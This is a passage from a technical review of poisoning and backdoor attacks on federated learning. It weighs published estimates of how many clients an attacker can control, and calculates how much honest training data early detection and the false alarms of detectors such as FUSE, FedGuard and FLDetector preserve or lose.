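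Recent work has not removed this trade-off. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a server prove that it excluded outliers and combined the remaining updates correctly. Making and checking the proofs takes minutes. The proofs don't reveal which updates the server rejected, or even how many, so attackers can't use them to find the detection threshold. However, the server sees every update. Lesaignoux and colleagues left out secure aggregation because it would have been too much for one paper. They explain that sorting, grouping and even comparing two numbers take much more computation when the inputs must stay hidden.

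As of 2026, a server can enforce size limits on hidden client updates with reasonable overhead if the model is small. Running a detector that compares hidden updates adds much more overhead or requires several servers. The detectors that performed best in earlier tests still require the server to see each client's update.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that researchers have greatly exaggerated the danger of untargeted attacks. Many attacks in the literature assume that a quarter of clients are malicious. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones.

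Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to alter the updates of at most 0.01% of clients, mainly because of the cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent devices that are already infected or build a new network of hijacked phones. It would then have to evade malware scanners and keep its code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords. Poisoning the data on a phone requires less access, so the researchers allow up to 0.1% for that.

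They tested these shares on three datasets, with plain averaging and no defence. The table shows accuracy.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but two of the accuracy losses they report from altered updates are 9 and 10 percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the loss on handwritten characters at only about 2 points. They also say that a drop in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company.

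The case for simple defences is stronger. With a size limit on updates, even attackers who controlled 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, the strongest attack lowered it by less than 5%. If this holds in deployed systems, a server could use secure aggregation with a size limit and no detectors, at least against untargeted attacks.

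Two choices in the experiments favour this conclusion. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruined a good model late in training would hardly change the result. They also picked only 25 to 50 clients per round, although they note that deployed systems may use as many as 5,000. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, at least one appears in about one round in 200 when the server picks 50 clients, but in about 39% of rounds when it picks 5,000. A single update can ruin a plain average if its size is not limited, so the results for plain averaging may not carry over to systems with large rounds. Averaging with a size limit should be less sensitive to the number of clients per round, since each malicious update has only a small effect.

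The argument from cost also depends on the size of the system. At $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million. In an app with 10,000 honest users, an attacker who spent $25,000 on 1,000 phones would control 9% of the clients.

Fake clients could cost an attacker even less. *MPAF* (2022) describes how an attacker can run many simulated Android phones on one computer, without infecting anyone's device. Xie and colleagues call this a practical threat and give next-word prediction on Android as an example. Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, assume that large companies can keep fake clients out. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning.

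Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) suggest in *Fake or Compromised?* that the two sides are describing different systems. Apps such as Gboard and Apple's Siri have strong protection against fake clients, so an attacker has to take over real phones and would control less than 1% of them. Apps that rely on less secure software, or social networks with many fake accounts, could have more than 10% fake clients. Internet-connected cameras and routers are in between, because attackers can buy access to hijacked ones. An attacker could take over a few of these devices and use their data to generate realistic training data for many fake ones.

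In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) assume a far larger share and test their detector with 90% of clients malicious. They write that more than 90% of registered accounts on certain mobile operating systems may already be compromised, citing *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019). That study is about the Chinese social network WeChat. Its detection system flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts each day, and over 96% of those flagged were fake. This is good evidence that people create fake accounts on a huge scale, but it doesn't show that attackers could control 90% of the clients in a federated system. The accounts were newly registered fakes rather than hijacked phones, and WeChat was using the system to catch them immediately.

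FedGuard may still be useful with fewer attackers. The server gives every client a small public dataset to include in its training, then checks how confidently each returned model classifies those examples. The server learns in advance, from simulated honest and malicious clients, which results are suspicious. Because FedGuard needs neither a client's history nor an honest majority, it could assess a phone's first update in round 1. However, the server needs access to individual models, and an attacker might avoid detection by training properly on the public examples and poisoning the rest.

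In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider it realistic that 1–10% of clients are malicious. This is at least 100 times the share of clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume could send altered updates. The next table compares the different assumptions when the server picks 1,000 clients at random.

| Source | Assumed malicious share | Expected malicious clients per round |
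|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, altered updates | At most 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, poisoned data | At most 0.1% | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| Xie and colleagues, main tests | 17% | 167 |
| Jiang and colleagues' *FedGuard* | 90% | 900 |

With the smallest share, nine rounds out of ten contain no attacker. At that share, a detector that caught every attacker but wrongly flagged 1% of honest clients would flag about 100 honest phones for each malicious one. At 10% malicious clients, it would flag about 11 attackers for each honest phone. Whether the detector is worth the honest data it wastes could therefore depend on the share of clients that are malicious.

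### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors. Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tabular data. They used 100 clients, and the server picked ten per round. In the realistic version of their tests, clients had different data, computing power and connections, and the attackers couldn't see honest updates or choose when to take part.

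The attacks became less reliable, but several still succeeded often on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. On one set of hospital records, only one attack stayed consistently effective. On shopping records, an attack that reached a high success rate also made ordinary accuracy collapse, which an operator would notice. Adding more malicious clients didn't always make an attack stronger.

Chen and colleagues may exaggerate how much random selection hinders attackers. They argue that when the server picks 10% of clients, an attack has only a 0.001% chance of lasting five rounds in a row. That is true for a single malicious client, but if 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the chance that the server picks at least one of them in each of five rounds is about 13%.

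Attacks also continue to improve. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the argument that researchers have overstated the threat, but warn against treating existing defences as secure. Their new untargeted attack lowered accuracy by 8–10% more than earlier attacks. This shows that defences can fail once an attacker controls enough clients, but not how many clients an attacker can get.

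### Attacks among institutions

A malicious share of 0.01% is impossible among ten hospitals, because one malicious hospital is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that poisoning is unlikely in this setting. Hospitals and banks sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, so an attacker would have to break into one and stay undetected throughout training. An institution that attacked its partners would risk legal action. Mouri and colleagues add that successful attacks typically need about 20% of clients, and that colluding attackers need a central point of control, whose discovery could end the attack. They consider collusion among institutions unrealistic, which is one reason they designed XFED to work without it.

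Among ten hospitals, however, 20% is only two. A hospital can also mislabel its records by accident, which neither a contract nor a secure network prevents, and it then sends much the same update as one that mislabels them on purpose. Before excluding a hospital, the operator can ask it to check its data, which isn't possible with anonymous phones.

### What platforms offer and what operators know

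Chen and colleagues compared 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from companies and five from universities. They list defences against poisoning, such as Krum, for only IBM's platform, Alibaba's platform and the university platform Flower. Five of the nine company platforms have no secure aggregation, so their servers could run a detector that reads individual updates. IBM's platform offers both secure aggregation and Krum, but ordinary Krum can't run on updates that the server can't see.

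The comparison covers software features, and several of the platforms are only for simulations, so it doesn't show what operators use or have added themselves. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that real applications, including Gboard, Siri and WeBank's credit-risk model, combined clients' updates only by plain averaging. But Jiang and colleagues note in *FedGuard* that Google and Apple have combined federated learning with differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals' data. Its usual form in federated learning also limits the size of each client's update, so these systems may already have the simple defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, although its purpose there is privacy.

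Neither side bases its estimate of malicious clients on recorded attacks against a deployed federated system. Shejwalkar and colleagues drew on surveys and discussions with experts, while their opponents relied mostly on what attackers could do with emulators and fake accounts. The real incident that Jiang and colleagues mention involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist and sexist language from users but didn't use federated learning.

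Even a long period without reported attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 82% accuracy can't know that it would have reached 85% without an attack. A backdoor can be even harder to notice. An operator that uses secure aggregation also can't search old updates for the source of an attack.

Chen and colleagues advise operators to test attacks under their own conditions and to watch for unexplained drops or swings in accuracy during training. This monitoring needs only the global model, so it works with secure aggregation, but it can't identify the malicious clients and is least informative in the first rounds.

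## How much training data early detection protects

The share of honest training that early detection protects depends on the unit of counting. For the same attack, reasonable counts range from 0.5% to 100%. For example, in a run of 200 rounds of equal size, one malicious client could send a poisoned update every round from round 1 until the server excludes it, either after round 10 or after round 100.

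### Rounds without a poisoned update

The simplest count is the share of rounds in which no poisoned update enters the global model. If the run has T rounds and the attacker poisons D of them before the server excludes it, then

share of clean rounds = 1 − D/T

This gives 95% for exclusion after round 10 and 50% after round 100. The percentage depends only on how long the attack lasts, not on when it starts.

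The formula assumes that all attackers leave at the same time and that all rounds matter equally. The second assumption conflicts with the theory of critical learning periods. If the first 20 rounds matter most, an attacker who stays for the first ten has poisoned half of them, and 95% is far too high an estimate of the protection.

When the server picks only some of the clients in each round, some rounds before the exclusion contain no attacker. If p is the share of rounds with at least one attacker, the share of clean rounds becomes 1 − pD/T. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and ten clients picked per round, p is about 67%, so exclusion after round 100 leaves 67% of the rounds clean instead of 50%. With a single malicious client among 100, p is 10%, and exclusion after round 100 leaves 95% clean, the same share as exclusion after round 10 when an attacker takes part in every round.

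### Honest training that starts from a clean model

A round without a poisoned update can still start from a damaged model. In the example, the honest clients start from an untouched model only in round 1, because every later model builds on a poisoned one. That is one round in 200, or 0.5%, whether the server excludes the attacker after round 10 or after round 100. If the first poisoned update arrives in round s of T, the share of rounds that start from an untouched model is s/T, so excluding the attacker sooner can't raise it by itself.

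If the server rolls back to the initial model and repeats the lost rounds, all 200 rounds behind the finished model are clean. This adds D rounds, so the whole run takes 210 rounds after early detection and 300 after late detection. If the operator can run only 200 rounds in total, 190 are clean after early detection and 100 after late detection, the same as in the first count. These figures assume that the server has found every attacker.

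Without rollback, this count is probably too strict, because it treats a model with a trace of poison like a ruined one. The formula from FL-WBC allows a less strict count. With the values used earlier, honest training removes about 5% of the remaining damage per round, so the damage falls below a tenth of its level at exclusion after 46 rounds. If a model counts as clean below that cutoff, which is arbitrary, 145 of the 200 rounds start from a clean model when the server excludes the attacker after round 10, and 55 when it excludes the attacker after round 100. For a backdoor that honest training barely affects, the count stays at one round in both cases.

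### Honest clients lost to false alarms

Suppose a detector wrongly expels a share f of the remaining honest clients with each verdict, expelled clients never return, and the errors are independent. After k verdicts per client,

share of honest clients left = (1 − f)ᵏ

If the false-alarm rate f is 2% per verdict, 82% of honest clients remain after 10 verdicts each and 36% after 50. If the server judges every client in each of the 200 rounds, 2% remain. To keep 95% of honest clients through 200 verdicts, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below about one in 3,900 verdicts.

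A server can therefore protect honest clients by judging them less often as well as more accurately. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* checks individual clients only in suspicious rounds. If 5% of rounds were wrongly flagged as suspicious, each client would be judged about 10 times in 200 rounds, and 82% of honest clients would remain, compared with 2% if clients were checked every round.

The two counts can be multiplied to compare a fast, careless detector with a slow, careful one:

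(1 − D/T) × (1 − f)ᵏ

Protected training data can be measured as the share of all planned honest updates that arrive after the attack has ended, from clients still in training. Suppose each detector judges every client once per round and stops when it has excluded the attacker. A fast detector that takes 10 rounds with a false positive rate of 2% scores 78%, while a slow one that takes 50 rounds with a rate of 0.1% scores 71%. If the fast detector's false positive rate rises to 3%, its score falls to 70%, just below the slow detector's. This measure gives no value to honest updates sent during the attack, which favours the fast detector.

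The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent, because a detector is likely to flag a client with unusual data repeatedly. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) report that detectors often mistake honest outliers for attackers. The detector in *SMTFL* (2025) found over 97.3% of malicious clients, but wrongly flagged more honest clients when their data were highly imbalanced.

Errors that repeatedly fall on the same honest clients expel fewer clients overall than independent errors, but they can remove nearly all of one group. Suppose 10% of honest clients hold unusual data and face a 20% risk of expulsion at each verdict, while the others face none. The first verdict expels 2% of honest clients on average, the same as with independent errors at a 2% rate. After 10 verdicts, 91% of honest clients remain, compared with 82% under independent errors, and after 50 verdicts, 90% remain,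 compared with 36%. However, only 11% of the clients with unusual data remain after 10 verdicts, and practically none after 50.

A defense can expel suspicious clients permanently or restrict them temporarily. In *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023), the server tests overlapping groups of clients, works out which clients are malicious, removes them and continues training with the rest. Bhaskar's (2026) method instead tracks how each client's loss develops, restricts a client for a while if its loss stalls or jumps, and lets it regain trust by behaving steadily.

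If a flagged client loses its current update and then sits out h more rounds, the long-run share of honest updates that the server uses is

(1 − f) / (1 + f × h)

With f at 2% and h at 10, this is 82%, however long training lasts. Attackers come back too, and if the detector catches 90% of poisoned updates, by the same formula an attacker gets one update accepted every 100 rounds. That may be enough for a backdoor if the server doesn't limit the update's size.

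### The data that leave with the attacker

Even a detector that finds every attacker in round 1 and excludes no honest clients can't keep all the training data, because excluding a malicious client also removes any useful data it holds. If malicious clients hold a share m of the data, at most 1 − m remains. This loss is negligible when 0.01% of a keyboard app's users are malicious, but among a few hospitals it can be most of the harm an attack does.

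In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured this on real medical data divided among four to six hospitals or regions. For each attack, Malkani also trained a control model without the attacking institution, while the others processed exactly the same batches of examples. The gap between the normal model and the control is the loss from the missing data, and the gap between the control and the attacked model is the damage from the poison. Detection can prevent only the damage from the poison.

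The table shows the losses when the largest institution attacked and the server used plain averaging weighted by data size. Losses are in percentage points of each task's measure: accuracy for heart disease, accuracy averaged over the classes for skin lesions, and the share of patient pairs the model ranks correctly by survival for breast cancer. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

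| Attacker | Share of training data | Lost with its data | Lost to the poison | Part that exclusion before round 1 would save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, heart disease | 41% | 1.9 | 15.7 | 89% |
| Northeast, breast cancer | 29% | 3.5 | 25.8 | 88% |
| Centre 0, skin lesions | 53% | 15.9 | 17.6 | 53% |

Robust aggregation reduces the damage that early detection can prevent. When the same institutions attacked under the unweighted median, the poison lowered performance by 3.8 points on skin lesions, 3.6 on breast cancer and 0 on heart disease. Losing their data lowered it by 7.5, 4.4 and 19.1 points. A server that already used the median would therefore gain little from finding these attackers early. However, Malkani used simple models, in which damage may be easier to contain than in a deep network, and also tested other attacks that are harder to detect.

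The results also show that a dataset's share of the records is a poor measure of its value. Cleveland holds 41% of the heart-disease records, yet its absence lowered performance by only 1.9 points under weighted averaging. Under the median, the drop was ten times as large, perhaps because the two smallest hospitals then outvote the one remaining large one.

Some of the data on a malicious client may be clean. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) includes a test in which attackers controlled 40% of clients but poisoned only a quarter of the examples on each. Accuracy fell by 0.81% on spam messages and 1.21% on Android malware. If the clients held equal amounts of data, excluding the attackers would have removed 40% of all examples to eliminate the 10% that were poisoned. Exclusion could easily have reduced accuracy more than the attack did. When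 attackers controlled 30% of clients and poisoned all of their examples, accuracy fell by 41.83% on spam, where exclusion would have been well worthwhile, but by only 3.25% on malware.

### When an expelled client holds rare data

Counting clients treats them as interchangeable. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) partly accepts this, arguing that false positives matter less in practice when most clients are honest. This is reasonable if the remaining clients hold data similar to that of the excluded ones, because the server then has fewer examples overall but still has some of each kind.

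This argument overlooks that the server can also exclude honest clients, as it did in an experiment in *FedSV* (2025). Malicious clients happened to hold half of the examples of three classes. The honest clients with the other half sent updates that were far from everyone else's, so the server never selected them. Accuracy fell because the model got no honest training on those classes.

The risk of losing rare data depends on how many clients hold it. If r honest clients hold a class and each is still in training with probability q, the chance that the server has lost all of them is (1 − q)ʳ. With a false positive rate of 2%, q is 36% after 50 verdicts. A class with one holder then has a 64% chance of disappearing, and a class with five holders has a 10% chance. After 10 verdicts, the figures are 18% and 0.02%. The risks are higher if detectors tend to flag clients that hold a rare class.

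Overall accuracy can hide such a loss, since a rare class contributes little to it. The excluded client's users are affected most. Malkani tested the control models on patients from the excluded hospital and found accuracy up to 34 points lower for heart disease and up to 42 points lower for skin lesions than when the hospital took part.

A server can waste data without expelling any clients. Centre 0 holds more than half of the skin-lesion images, so it alone determines a median weighted by data. The other five centres, with 47% of the images, stayed in training but had practically no influence on the model, even with no attack. This server would still score 100% on the share of honest clients kept.

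*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) warns that a filter for outliers may discard minority perspectives. Filtering can harm clients as well as the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists what a wrongly flagged client can lose, including its reputation, payments for taking part and access to later projects, and asks developers whether this does more harm than an undetected attacker would. Clients who expect such treatment may not join, which leaves their data out of every count.

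### What published figures allow

Judging by its title, *Early round detection protocols* (Pathak, Mundra and colleagues, *Computer Networks*, 2026) is the work closest to this question and covers strategies against untargeted attacks. Its record in the bibliographic database Researchr contains no abstract or results, so it gives no figure for the share of data or clients protected.

*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting such a share. It studies a form of training meant to help clients for whom the model works badly. Each client multiplies its update by its current loss, so clients with a high loss get more influence, but their large updates can look like attacks. FUSE uses 20 labelled examples per class to estimate how honest training on each class would change the model. It then rejects updates that are implausibly large or that no mixture of classes could explain.

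Each round of the test included ten honest clients and four malicious ones. Sun and colleagues counted rejections over the first 300 rounds and across seven attacks, and looked separately at the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss. H-nobs, an older defence that filters updates by size, rejected 22–36% of these high-loss updates, depending on the dataset. BOBA, which looks for mixtures of classes but doesn't allow for the scaling by loss, rejected at most 6%, but caught only 14–37% of poisoned updates. FUSE rejected at most 10% of the high-loss honest updates and caught 86–99.8% of the poisoned ones.

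These rates determine the share of all honest updates that FUSE kept. It always rejects four updates per round, so it rejects one honest update for each poisoned one it misses. If it catches a share c of the poisoned updates, it keeps 1 − 4 × (1 − c)/10 of the honest ones. That comes to 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 98.4% on handwritten digits and 94.3% on news articles.

The average for news articles obscures FUSE's failure against A Little Is Enough, where it caught no poisoned updates. All four rejections in each round therefore fell on honest clients, and FUSE kept only 60% of their updates. It would also reject four of ten honest updates if there were no attack. Sun and colleagues tested this case on the digits by measuring retained fair mass, roughly the share of the honest clients' loss-based weight that survives the filter. It fell to 61% in the worst case. Accuracy barely changed, so reporting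 accuracy alone would have missed this loss.

The next table extends the calculation to detectors with published false positive rates. The FUSE rate follows from the figure given above for digits. The others come from Dou and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, in which 30% of clients were malicious. The last two columns assume that errors are independent and that the server permanently expels every flagged client, which it did in none of these tests.

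| Detector and attack | False positive rate | Honest clients left after 10 verdicts | After 50 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE, average of seven attacks | 1.6% | 85% | 45% |
| FLDetector, trim attack | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| SafeFL, adaptive attack | 6% | 54% | 5% |
| FreqFed, trim attack | 14% | 22% | Under 0.1% |

None of these detectors is accurate enough for the server to check clients every round and expel any client after a single flag. If the server skips only the flagged update, it keeps 86% of honest updates even with FreqFed. The detectors' error rates are averages over hundreds of rounds and may well be higher in the first ten.

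The share of clean rounds is harder to calculate, because few papers report when the server excluded each attacker. FLDetector starts in round 50, so if an attack begins at the start of a 200-round run, at most about 75% of rounds could be clean, not counting any restart. FLForensics, the method from *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, runs after training, so an attacker who takes part throughout leaves no clean rounds. But it classifies each client only once, and its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was zero under every attack, so it would expel no honest clients. A simplified variant had a false positive rate above 10%, wrongly flagging at least eight honest clients.

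Another possible measure is the honest clients' share of the weight in the average. *Active defense framework against Byzantine attacks in federated learning* (Ren, Chen and Qu, 2026) uses it to evaluate a defence that sends clients special test models and adjusts each client's weight according to its replies. Honest updates held more than 90% of the weight in most of the attack scenarios. How good that is depends on the proportion of attackers, since plain averaging already gives honest clients 90% of the weight when all clients have equal amounts of data and a tenth of them are malicious. The measure also ignores false alarms, so a server that kept one honest client and expelled everyone else would score 100%.

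There is no common measure, then, and final accuracy can't replace one. To make the counts possible, a paper would have to report:

- the round in which the attack began, the rounds with a poisoned update, and the round in which the server excluded each attacker
- true and false positive rates for each round, or at least separately for the first 10 or 20
- how many verdicts each client faced, and how long a flagged client stayed out
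- how much data the wrongly excluded clients held, by class
- how many rounds the server repeated after a rollback
- the accuracy of a control run without the malicious clients, overall and on each client's own data

Most of these figures are already in the logs of any simulation, where the researchers know which clients are malicious. The control run takes extra computation, but without it a reader can't tell whether the model did worse because the defence failed to stop the attack or because the model lacked the attacker's data.
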